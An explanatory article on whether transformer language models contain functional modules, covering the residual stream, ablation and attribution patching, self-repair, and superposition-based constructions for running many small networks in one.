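# Functional modules and the shared residual stream in transformers

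## The residual stream and what a functional module would be

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, or other data split into a sequence, through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each position in the sequence, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A functional module is a part of a network whose removal impairs one kind of task and largely spares the others, much as damage to a small area of the brain can leave a person unable to recognise faces but otherwise able to see. Because all the layers share one stream, it is not obvious that a transformer can contain such parts. People comparing activity in Meta's OPT language models across kinds of text raised this problem in an online exchange in 2022, and researchers have since tested it more directly.

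### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The embedding matrix is a table with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model looks up the row for each input token, and that row is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. In small models $d$ is in the hundreds and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that set out the residual-stream view of transformers.

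Two kinds of component then work on the streams: attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads move information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and depend on how well the stream at $i$ matches the stream at each earlier position. The matrix $W_V$ shrinks each stream to a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head averages these short vectors by weight, $W_O$ expands the result to $d$ numbers again, and the head adds it to the stream at $i$. In "The keys on the table", a head at "table" might put most of its weight on "keys", and so bring the plural to the place where the model has to choose between "is" and "are".

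An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network" or FFN) works on one position at a time:

$$m = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The neurons are the hidden units between the two matrices. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function $g$. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed vector of $d$ numbers, and the layer adds up the scaled vectors from all its neurons. Zeroing one neuron therefore removes exactly one vector from the layer's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the input weights as a pattern detector and the output vector as what the layer adds when the pattern is present.

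After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An ordinary transformer runs every head and every neuron on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, so the engineers have built in a division. The harder question is about divisions that training produces in a network designed without any.

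### The stream as a sum

Each layer $l$ adds the outputs of its heads and of its MLP to what was there before. Unrolled over all $L$ layers, the final stream at a position is

$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l$$

that is, the token's embedding plus everything that any component has added at that position. Nothing else happens to the stream.

A component reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix ($W_V$ for a head's content, $W_{\text{in}}$ for an MLP layer). This linear projection keeps some directions of the stream and drops others. A single neuron reads along one direction, so its weighted sum stays the same if another component changes the stream only at right angles to that direction. A component writes to the stream through a second linear projection, $W_O$ or $W_{\text{out}}$, and can write only in the directions that this matrix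 can produce. One component therefore receives another's output directly only to the extent that the directions written overlap with the directions read.

The sum invites a mistake, which is to think that the components work independently because their outputs add. The direct contributions to the logits do add, since multiplying the sum by $W_U$ gives one term per component. But each term depends on earlier ones. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of two layers, each with a single head that does nothing except multiply the stream by one matrix, $W^1$ or $W^2$:

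$$f(x) = xW_U + xW^1W_U + xW^2W_U + xW^1W^2W_U$$

The last term comes from the second head reading what the first one wrote, so removing either head eliminates it. A real model with dozens of layers has such joint terms throughout, and the damage from removing a component includes the loss of every joint term that involves it.

Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each read by a factor that depends on the stream's overall size. Elhage and colleagues treat that factor as a constant and fold it into the reading matrix, which is a fair simplification for most purposes. But a very large write by one component changes the scale at which all later components read.

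Linearity also affects what can count as a "part". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The thirteenth number in the stream is therefore no more special than any other direction. Individual neurons are special because the function $g$ acts on each of them separately. The sensible candidates for removal are heads, neurons, and subspaces of the stream (sets of directions, at any angle to the coordinates).

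Some language models from 2026 replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) both describe models with this design, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections; Motif 3 has four streams. Before each layer, a learned matrix mixes the streams into one vector. The layer works on that vector, and another matrix spreads the result over the streams again. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, zeroed two at a time and then restored one. Restoring one stream undid, on average, between 58 and 84 per cent of the disturbance to the model's predictions, depending on the pair. This looks more like overlap than a division into modules, although they measured next-token prediction in general and not separate tasks.

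### Four meanings of "module"

Much of the disagreement over modules comes from the word's different meanings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book brought the word into cognitive science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features he gave for modular systems, including speed, innateness and a restricted subject matter. Four meanings of the word are relevant to transformers.

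A module can be a part specialised for one kind of input, such as a set of neurons that are active on Chinese text and nearly inactive on English. Fodor called this domain specificity.

A functional module can also be a part specialised for a step of computation, such as working out which noun a verb has to agree with, whether the text is a recipe or a court judgment. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, defend a similarly broad notion for the human mind, in which a module is anything with a specialised function and need not be automatic or sealed off.

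Testing a network by input topic can miss modules that perform processing steps. Suppose each module in a network performs a different step, and an experimenter sorts the test questions into biology, law and history. All three topics need nearly all the steps, so removing any one module harms performance on the three about equally, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network has no modules. To find a module for a step, one needs tasks that differ in whether they use that step.

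Fodor cared most about encapsulation, the property of being closed to outside information. His classic illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the viewer's knowledge does not affect what the visual system computes. No component of a transformer is encapsulated by design, because whatever earlier components wrote is there in the stream. A component whose reading matrix drops most directions comes closest, but it is encapsulated only to a degree.

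Finally, a module can be a part that is removable on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such a system functionally dissociable, meaning that damage can disable it with little or no effect on the others. Its examples from neurology include people who have lost face recognition, colour vision or complex syntax but are otherwise cognitively normal.

Here, "functional module" means a part of the network whose removal has a selective effect. The part need not be in one place. A few thousand neurons scattered over forty layers qualify if removing them together has that effect. A part can fit any of the other meanings and fail this removal test, but those meanings are still useful. Specialisation for an input suggests which neurons to try removing, specialisation for a step indicates what the removed part was doing, and limited reading would explain why the rest of the network keeps working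 without it.

The opposite of a functional module is distributed processing, in which the same parts serve many kinds of task, so removing a part never affects just one of them. Distributed processing differs from distributed coding, in which the network spreads a single feature over many neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) explain why in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Rotating two separate computations together makes every neuron take part in both, but the computations still occupy separate subspaces, and either can be removed without the other.

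### The tests

The simplest measurement is selectivity, which is how much more strongly a part responds to one kind of input than to others. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning often use it as a stand-in for modularity, as Saha and colleagues note, because it requires no intervention.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry that information, but this doesn't show that any later component uses it.

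Ablation removes a part's contribution and measures what the model can no longer do. Experimenters can set the activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a different input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the unusual state rather than from losing the part. Ablation can also understate a part's importance, because later components sometimes make up for a missing one (self-repair).

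Ablation is also slow if one wants to try every neuron separately. Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards, has 458,752 of them by the count of Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. Attribution patching is a shortcut. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, start from pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They run the model on both and record every neuron's activation. They also compute the gradient of the logit difference between the two answers, which tells how fast that difference changes as each activation changes. The estimated effect of swapping in a neuron's activation from the other input is then

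$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

where $M$ is the logit difference, $a$ the activation on the original input and $a'$ the activation on the alternative. To take invented numbers: if a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first sum and 3.5 on the second, and the gradient is −0.4, the swap should cut the lead of "101" over "102" by about 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give such an estimate for all neurons at once.

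Attribution patching gives only an estimate, because it treats the rest of the network as linear. In one test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between components correlated weakly with the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. Layer normalisation seemed a likely cause, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the estimates hardly improved in a version of GPT-2 Small without it. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to nonlinear operations downstream of the neuron. The method is therefore good for shortlisting candidates, which is how Han and colleagues used it. They ablated the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task to see whether other tasks in the same domain suffered and tasks in other domains did not.

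A damage matrix collects the results of such ablations. Each row stands for the domain whose parts the experimenter removed and each column for the domain tested afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues subtract from every entry the damage done by removing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, since removing two per cent of any network may hurt it somewhat. Here is a small example with invented numbers, in percentage points of accuracy lost beyond the random baseline:

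| Neurons removed | Arithmetic | Translation | Physics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 30 | 1 | 24 |
| Translation | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Physics | 3 | 1 | 14 |

Removing the arithmetic neurons harms arithmetic and spares translation, and removing the translation neurons does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the best evidence of separate machinery. An effect in only one direction would not be enough, because a more fragile task will fail first under almost any damage. Physics and arithmetic show only a one-way effect, since removing the physics neurons hurts physics and leaves arithmetic nearly intact, but removing the arithmetic neurons hurts both. Physics problems may use arithmetic as a step and also have some machinery of their own, or they may just be easier to disrupt, and we can't tell which from these numbers. If processing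 were fully distributed across the three domains, all nine entries in the table would be about the same size.

### Where a boundary could lie

In the brain, a lesion can cut off one region together with its wiring, but a transformer's components have no such separate wiring. An arithmetic neuron and a translation neuron active at the same position both add to the same $d$ numbers, and any later component can read both contributions. The boundary between two modules might run between neurons and heads, which have their own weights. It might instead run between directions in the stream. The stream can carry more features than it has dimensions if their directions are nearly perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Or there might be no boundary, because so many components write to and read from the same vector that each of them serves every task.

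## The case that a shared stream makes processing distributed

Engineers and biologists usually recognise a module by its narrow interface. A printer exchanges data with a laptop through one cable, and the retina connects to the rest of the brain through the optic nerve. Far more goes on inside each part than passes between them, so someone with only a wiring diagram could guess where one module ends and the next begins. A transformer's components have no such narrow interface, because any later component can read what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream.

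Suppose some neurons in layer 10 start to specialise in French grammar during training. If their output also makes legal English slightly easier to predict, later layers can use it at once, because it is already in the vector they read. Gradient descent keeps any such use that lowers the loss, and there is no obvious pressure against it. On this view, after trillions of tokens, most parts will have gained so many other uses that no part serves only one kind of task.

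### How open the stream is

*information flow in transformers*, a post by the blogger nostalgebraist, explains the main restriction on what a head can read from the stream. A head in layer 5 can look back at earlier words, but it can read only what their streams held when they reached layer 5. If layer 30 worked out something useful about an earlier word, no head before layer 31 can use it. This restriction allows a model to process all the words of a training text in parallel. It separates early processing from late processing whatever the text is about, so it doesn't keep the processing of French separate from the processing of law.

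A layer's contribution to the stream may also not last. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The contributions of layers further apart were not opposed on average.

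The researchers scaled one layer's contribution up and down to test whether the next layer was responding to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition. The next layer was also selective, cancelling many of the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output almost completely and strengthening others by about half.

Neighbouring layers depend heavily on each other, so a single layer is a poor candidate for a module. But the next layer responds quite differently to different directions of the stream, as it would need to if modules shared the stream.

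### Scarce channels and scarce modules

Whether modules form depends partly on what a network has by default and what training has to build. John Wentworth (2023) compared two situations in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*. In the first, twelve people live in a house of 46 square metres. Everyone knows what everyone else is doing, and privacy takes work, so modules are scarce. In the second, a few hundred fur trappers are spread over half of Montana. Each is on his own by default, and getting a message to anyone is difficult, so channels are scarce.

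Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had supervised the 2022 comparison of OPT's activity, proposed that a randomly initialised neural network loses nearly all the information in its input. In his account, training has to adjust every part along a route before useful information can travel from one end to the other. It builds only the channels that lower the loss, and keeps them as small as possible. If he is right, modules exist by default and training adds a few connections between them.

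The residual stream looks much more like the crowded house. In the comments under *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, Erik Jenner first objected to the general claim, arguing that if all layers have the same width and the nonlinear function is reversible, random weights almost always give a reversible network, which loses no information. Wentworth largely accepted this for the simplest way of modelling a network. Jenner thought the real problem was that an untrained network doesn't pass information in an easily usable form, which would need a different measure.

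The commenter MadHatter then argued that transformers in particular start with scarce modules. Before training, the attention weights are nearly uniform, so each head adds roughly the average of all the earlier streams, multiplied by $W_V W_O$. A small change to the stream at any position therefore slightly changes every later stream. MadHatter tried to measure the information in the residual streams of an untrained network the size of GPT-2 Small, using the trained GPT-2 as a proxy for what there is to know about text. The estimates were rather high. They fell as the sample grew, apparently towards a level above zero, but MadHatter could not rule out estimation error.

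Wentworth replied that the existence of an influence is not enough, because one also has to know how many independent things it can carry. He proposed nudging many upstream places and checking whether the changes downstream all lie in a few directions. For a pair of positions $j$ and $i$, the matrix to examine is the Jacobian

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial x^L_i}{\partial x^0_j}$$

which tells how the final stream at $i$ responds to small changes in the starting stream at $j$. Its singular values measure how strongly the network passes on a change in each of $d$ perpendicular directions. A few large values and many near zero would mean a thin channel. Many values of similar size would mean a broad one, and broad channels between most parts of the network would mean that modules are scarce.

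MadHatter computed this near the end of a 1,024-token text, for a position paired with itself and for a pair of positions two tokens apart. Many singular values were close to zero, and many others were not much smaller than the largest. Pairing a position with itself also biases the result towards a broad channel, because the stream carries its own contents forward. MadHatter noted that a real answer would require the same calculation over many tokens, which nobody in the exchange did.

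Even a clear answer would describe the network before training. MadHatter thought that the trained transformer was closer to scarce channels than the untrained one, which would mean that training creates separations. Wentworth added that when modules are scarce, a reusable part forms only if the same task recurs in different contexts in the data. Language meets this condition, since verbs have to agree with their subjects and quotation marks have to close in nearly every kind of text. I therefore expect scarce modules to make separate parts harder to form, but not impossible.

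### Looking for modules in the wiring

Methods that find modules from a network's weights alone do badly on transformers. One such method, graph clustering, treats each neuron as a node and the size of each weight as the strength of a connection, then looks for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. A common score for a proposed grouping is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

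where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of node $i$'s connections, and $m$ is the total over the whole network. The last factor is 1 if both nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is high when the groups contain more of the connections than chance would put there. Daniel Filan and colleagues used a related measure on small image classifiers around 2020, and found that many of them divided more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled.

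In those classifiers a neuron connects only to the next layer, but in a transformer its output reaches every later neuron through the stream. The strength of each connection depends on how much the direction the earlier neuron writes overlaps with the direction the later one reads. Even two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude, so nearly all of the roughly hundred billion pairs of neurons in Mistral-7B have at least a weak connection.

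Attention makes graph clustering even harder. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that connect positions change with every input, and the number of nodes grows with the number of tokens, so there is no single graph to cluster. Graph clustering also has a weakness in ordinary MLPs, because it adds up connection strengths even when two neurons send signals that cancel.

A 2022 study comparing OPT's activity looked for a bottleneck between modules. If modules exchange short summaries, information should pass through a small number of dimensions somewhere in the network, and a Jacobian taken across that point should have few non-zero singular values. This test fails because the skip connection carries the stream past each layer unchanged. A block that turns $x$ into $x + f(x)$ has the Jacobian $I + J_f$. If $f$ passes everything through $k$ dimensions, $J_f$ has rank $k$, but $I + J_f$ still has rank at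 least $d - k$. With $d = 768$ and a bottleneck only 10 dimensions wide, at least 758 dimensions still get through.

They therefore dropped the skip connection and examined single blocks of OPT-125M. The attention block showed no clear bottleneck with either 2 or 34 tokens. The MLP block had about 1,240 non-zero singular values out of 1,536 for 2 tokens, and about 9,200 out of 26,112 for 34 tokens. But an MLP processes each position separately, so this is not an interface between parts of the network. The count probably reflects how many neurons were active, since an OPT neuron outputs exactly zero on many inputs. Longer texts quickly became impractical, since the matrix for 768 tokens would have taken up about 1.4 terabytes.

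These failed searches are weak evidence for distributed processing, because a skip connection hides a bottleneck whether or not the network has modules.

### Self-repair

Experiments that damage a model provide better evidence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete played. They removed one attention layer at a time, by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

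They compared the drop in that logit with the layer's direct effect, which is its own term in the sum that makes up the logit. The drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose the removed layer's output. In most layers it was smaller. This compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, it explained 92 per cent of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed.

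"The Hydra Effect" describes examples in which removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, did so less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it had not learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

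If a network can lose a whole attention layer and recover most of the answer, the ability doesn't seem to be in that layer. This is the best argument for distributed processing. But McGrath and colleagues also found that the layers were only loosely coupled. In the examples, one attention layer compensated for the loss, and the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. If every part were working on every task, removing one layer should have affected more of the others.

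Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed it, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcorrected, and the right answer became more likely without the head.

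Some of this comes from normalisation and involves no other component. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The final normalisation divides by the stream's size, so everything left in it counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose heads and MLP run side by side, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

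where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal. To take invented numbers, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the scaling factor falls by 2 per cent. The first term is then about +0.3 and the second about −0.51, so the logit drops by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

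Another part comes from neurons that were opposing the removed head. If one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the second's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. This looks like repair, but it is only the loss of opposition. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this argument about a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small, supplying the missing name in sentences like "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to". Seven heads fit the paper's account of how heads respond to ablation, and all seven were already pushing against the answer in the undamaged model.

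Heads known to suppress copying don't seem to account for all the compensation that follows when other heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in GPT-2 XL. The network recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components other than the removed heads and the known copy-suppressing heads. Some compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M when the retrieval heads stayed active but had their weights rounded to 4 bits, so it doesn't occur only when heads are removed.

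### Whether spare parts mean distributed processing

Several parts can serve one task without serving any others, so a task with backup parts can still have its own module. For example, a transformer could have a module for copying names that consists of the heads that normally do the job and the heads that can take over if those fail.

The name task in GPT-2 Small supports this reading. Three heads do most of the copying, and eight others are documented backups. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups start copying names when they receive the stream that the main heads normally read. They attribute this to both groups responding to the same signal, which the main heads usually remove before the backups can read it.

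Testing heads one at a time misses such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small other than the three main ones by how much damage removing each does to the intact network. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This rose to 94 per cent when the heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed.

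Because of self-repair, an experimenter who removes too little of a module can miss it. But self-repair doesn't show that a module exists, since the backup heads may also do other tasks. To test for one, an experimenter would have to remove the main heads and their backups together, then check whether the model can still do unrelated tasks. Not every part seems to have a backup, either. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that heads which attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence did not seem to be repaired.

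### Training a network to show its modules

If redundancy hides modules, training a network to be less redundant might expose them. Kerce (2026) tried this in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, using small transformers with six layers and six heads per layer, trained on grade-school texts. He split the residual stream in two. One part holds the token's embedding and never changes, and the other starts at zero and collects everything the heads and MLP layers add. Each head also has a learned gate that can reduce its output.

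He trained two networks of this design. The control had the usual loss on the final prediction. The other also had to predict the next token from the stream after every earlier layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} + 0.1\sum_{l=0}^{4}\frac{l+1}{6}\,\mathcal{L}_l$$

The idea is that a layer that has to make progress by itself can't rely on later layers to do the work or duplicate what other layers do. Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer, chosen by what they attended to. "Entity" heads track mentions of people and things, and "anchor" heads attend to syntactic landmarks. The tasks were to keep a word's capitalisation, choose a pronoun of the right gender, and resolve ambiguous pronouns using knowledge of the world (Winograd schemas). The table gives the average change in the probability of the right answer, in per cent.

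| Task | Cases | Heads removed | Loss at every layer | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

Kerce concludes that the extra losses expose modules which redundancy would otherwise conceal, with effects 5 to 23 times those in the control. The figure of 23 doesn't support this. It comes from the Winograd task, where removing the heads slightly helped, and the 95 per cent intervals for both networks include zero (−0.38 to 3.12 and −0.12 to 0.23), so the ratio between the two effects has little meaning. Individual Winograd cases did vary much more in the network with the extra losses, with a standard deviation of 6.32 against 0.63, so its predictions depended more on those heads, whether the heads helped or hurt.

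The capitalisation result is based on eight cases, and Kerce reports it inconsistently. A second chart of the same ablation shows −2.7 per cent for the network with the extra losses and −0.7 per cent for the control, a ratio of about 4.

For gender, the comparison depends on which heads are removed. Removing the entity heads reduced the control's performance by 3.3 per cent, more than any removal reduced the other network's on that task. The control may process gender in different heads, since heads with the same number need not have the same function in two networks trained with different losses. If so, its main gender effect is no smaller than the other network's, and the ratio of 6.7 comes from removing the wrong pair of heads.

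Another problem is that the heads are all in the last layer, so no later head could have taken over from them in the control. Only the final MLP layer and the normalisation could have compensated, and Kerce's measure doesn't distinguish such compensation from the heads having contributed little to begin with.

Larger task sets could resolve some of these doubts, but the extra losses also changed what the network learned. In the network trained with them, 26 per cent of predictions settled within the first two layers, compared with 5 per cent in the control. The losses may therefore have created a division of labour that the control never had. The control is not an ordinary transformer either, as Kerce acknowledges, because it has a frozen token stream and gates. Evidence that ordinary models contain hidden modules has to come from models trained in the ordinary way.

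## The case that separate modules can share one stream

Components of a transformer can share the residual stream by using different directions, much as radio stations share the air by using different frequencies. If some components write only in certain directions and others read only in directions perpendicular to those, the second group receives nothing from the first, although both use the same vector.

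### When one component cannot affect another

Suppose component A is an MLP layer whose neurons have the activations $h$. It adds $hW_{\text{out}}^A$ to the stream, and a later component B then reads

$$(x + hW_{\text{out}}^A)\,W_{\text{in}}^B = xW_{\text{in}}^B + h\,W_{\text{out}}^A W_{\text{in}}^B$$

The last term is everything that B receives directly from A. It is zero for every possible $h$ exactly when

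$$W_{\text{out}}^A W_{\text{in}}^B = 0$$

The isolation condition holds when every direction module A can write to the residual stream is perpendicular to every direction module B reads from it. The product of B's input matrix and A's output matrix is then zero. Elhage and colleagues call such a product "virtual weights" because it acts like a direct connection between two layers, however many layers lie between them. Each entry is the strength of the connection from one neuron in A to one neuron in B.

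An attention head reads the stream through three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the condition has to hold for each of them. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the queries and keys from which the head computes its attention weights, and $W_V$ extracts the content that the head copies. If the condition holds only for $W_V$, A can't change what the head copies from a given position, but it can change which positions the head copies from.

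The condition also covers only direct influence. A third component might read A's output and write something based on it in a direction that B reads. Two modules are fully separate inside the network only if no chain of components connects them. Even then, their effects interact at the output, because softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to one. A module that raises one token's logit therefore lowers the probability of every other token.

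A network can meet the condition more easily when the stream is less crowded. Elhage and colleagues note that attention heads work with only 64 or 128 dimensions each, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces. But they also expect heavy demand for space. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has, too many for each to have a direction to itself.

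### How many modules fit

If a stream has 4,096 dimensions and each module needs a subspace of 128 dimensions, then 32 modules can share the stream without interfering with each other, as long as their subspaces are perpendicular. Fitting more modules requires the subspaces to overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

The cost of overlapping is easiest to calculate for single features. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, hence the 1/64 given earlier for 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a neuron reads along the unit direction $u$, where a feature of size 1 is present, while $m$ other features of size 1 are active in random directions $v_i$. The neuron reads

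$$x \cdot u = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \cdot u$$

The terms in the sum have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms. With $m$ other features active, the noise is typically about $\sqrt{m/4096}$, which is 0.125 for 64 features and 0.5 for 1,024.

Suppose the neuron treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that its feature is present. It then makes a false detection about 3 times in 100,000 at a noise level of 0.125, and about one time in six at a noise level of 0.5.

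The number of features active at once matters much more than the number stored, which does not appear in the formula. A million directions can share the stream if only 64 are in use at any one position. A larger collection does contain some pairs that overlap more than usual. Among a million random directions, the one closest to $u$ will overlap with it by about 0.08, compared with a typical 0.016, but this is still small.

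The same is true of whole modules, but they fill the stream sooner. If each module writes a vector of length 1 in its own random 128-dimensional subspace, the part of that vector that lies in any other module's subspace has a length of about 0.18. With eight other modules active, the combined noise in a module's subspace is half as long as the module's own signal. Perpendicular subspaces could carry all nine without noise. Superposition is therefore worth using only if most modules are inactive most of the time, which seems plausible for language, since few sentences involve French grammar, arithmetic and chemistry together.

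### Small networks inside a large one

Modules also have to compute with the vectors they store and read. If there are too many modules for each to have its own neurons, they have to share neurons as well as the stream. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many neural networks in one set of weights and retrieved them individually. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) wanted a large network that could run several small networks in the same forward pass.

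They start with $T$ small networks that perform unrelated tasks, each with its own narrow residual stream. Each small network $t$ gets a random subspace of the large stream, defined by a matrix $E_t$ whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors. The large stream holds the sum of all the small ones, $x = \sum_s a_s E_s$, where $a_s$ is the state of small network $s$. To recover its own state, network $t$ multiplies by the transpose of its matrix:

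$$xE_t^\top = a_t + \sum_{s \neq t} a_s E_s E_t^\top$$

In this construction the entries of every $E_s E_t^\top$ are small, typically about one over the square root of the large stream's width, but exact isolation would require them to be zero. The small networks therefore have to tolerate some noise.

Bushnaq and Mendel let small networks share the neurons of a large network by assigning each small-network neuron to several large-network neurons, and each large-network neuron to several small networks. If two active small networks need the same large-network neuron, it gives the wrong output for at least one of them. The large network averages the outputs of all the neurons assigned to the same small-network neuron, and since most of them are right, the average is nearly right. These errors vanish as the large network gets wider, so most of the noise comes from the overlapping subspaces.

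Let each small network have a stream of width $d$ and $m$ neurons per layer, the large network a stream of width $D$ and $M$ neurons per layer, and let $k$ small networks be active at once. Apart from a logarithmic factor and the scale of the activations, the noise is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,T\,m\,d}{M\,D}}$$

The number of small networks that fit therefore grows with $MD$, roughly the number of weights in a layer, not just with the number of neurons $M$. Unlike in the earlier calculation, the number of networks stored ($T$) also matters.

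The formula works for one layer but underestimates how errors build up over several, and some of the mathematics was wrong, according to a note added to the post in 2025. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) explains the problem and gives a corrected construction. An inactive module's weights are still in the network. Some of the signal from the active modules leaks into the inactive ones, and their weights transform it. In the next layer, the result leaks back into the active modules as noise. Each stored module adds a little to this noise, which is why $T$ appears in the formula.

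The corrected version uses neurons with the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, to block the leak. It makes four assumptions:

- only a few modules, $z$, are active on any forward pass;
- an inactive module ignores small disturbances;
- all of an inactive module's neurons are at zero;
- the weights of different modules are uncorrelated.

The last two only keep the construction simple. The second is essential, because it makes leaked noise die out unless the noise passes through a neuron that an active module is using. The construction limits those cases by ensuring that no two small neurons share more than one large neuron and by changing the assignment from layer to layer.

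The post proves this for a plain stack of MLP layers without a residual stream, and says that the result extends to residual networks with a different way of embedding the modules. If $d$ and $D$ now stand for the neurons per layer in a small and in the large network, the typical error in an active module from layer 2 onwards is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(l-1)\,z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}$$

where $l$ is the layer. For every module to work on every input, including the least lucky one, the number of modules can be at most about

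$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width, so computing with features is far more expensive than storing them.

For a layer of 4,096 neurons and modules of 128, the formula gives 1,024 modules if one is active at a time and 64 if four are. With six active it gives 28, fewer than the 32 that would fit if each had its own neurons. The formula leaves out constants, so these figures show only the trend. Doubling the number of active modules cuts the number that fit to a quarter, so running twice as many modules at once still takes more neurons than storing twice as many.

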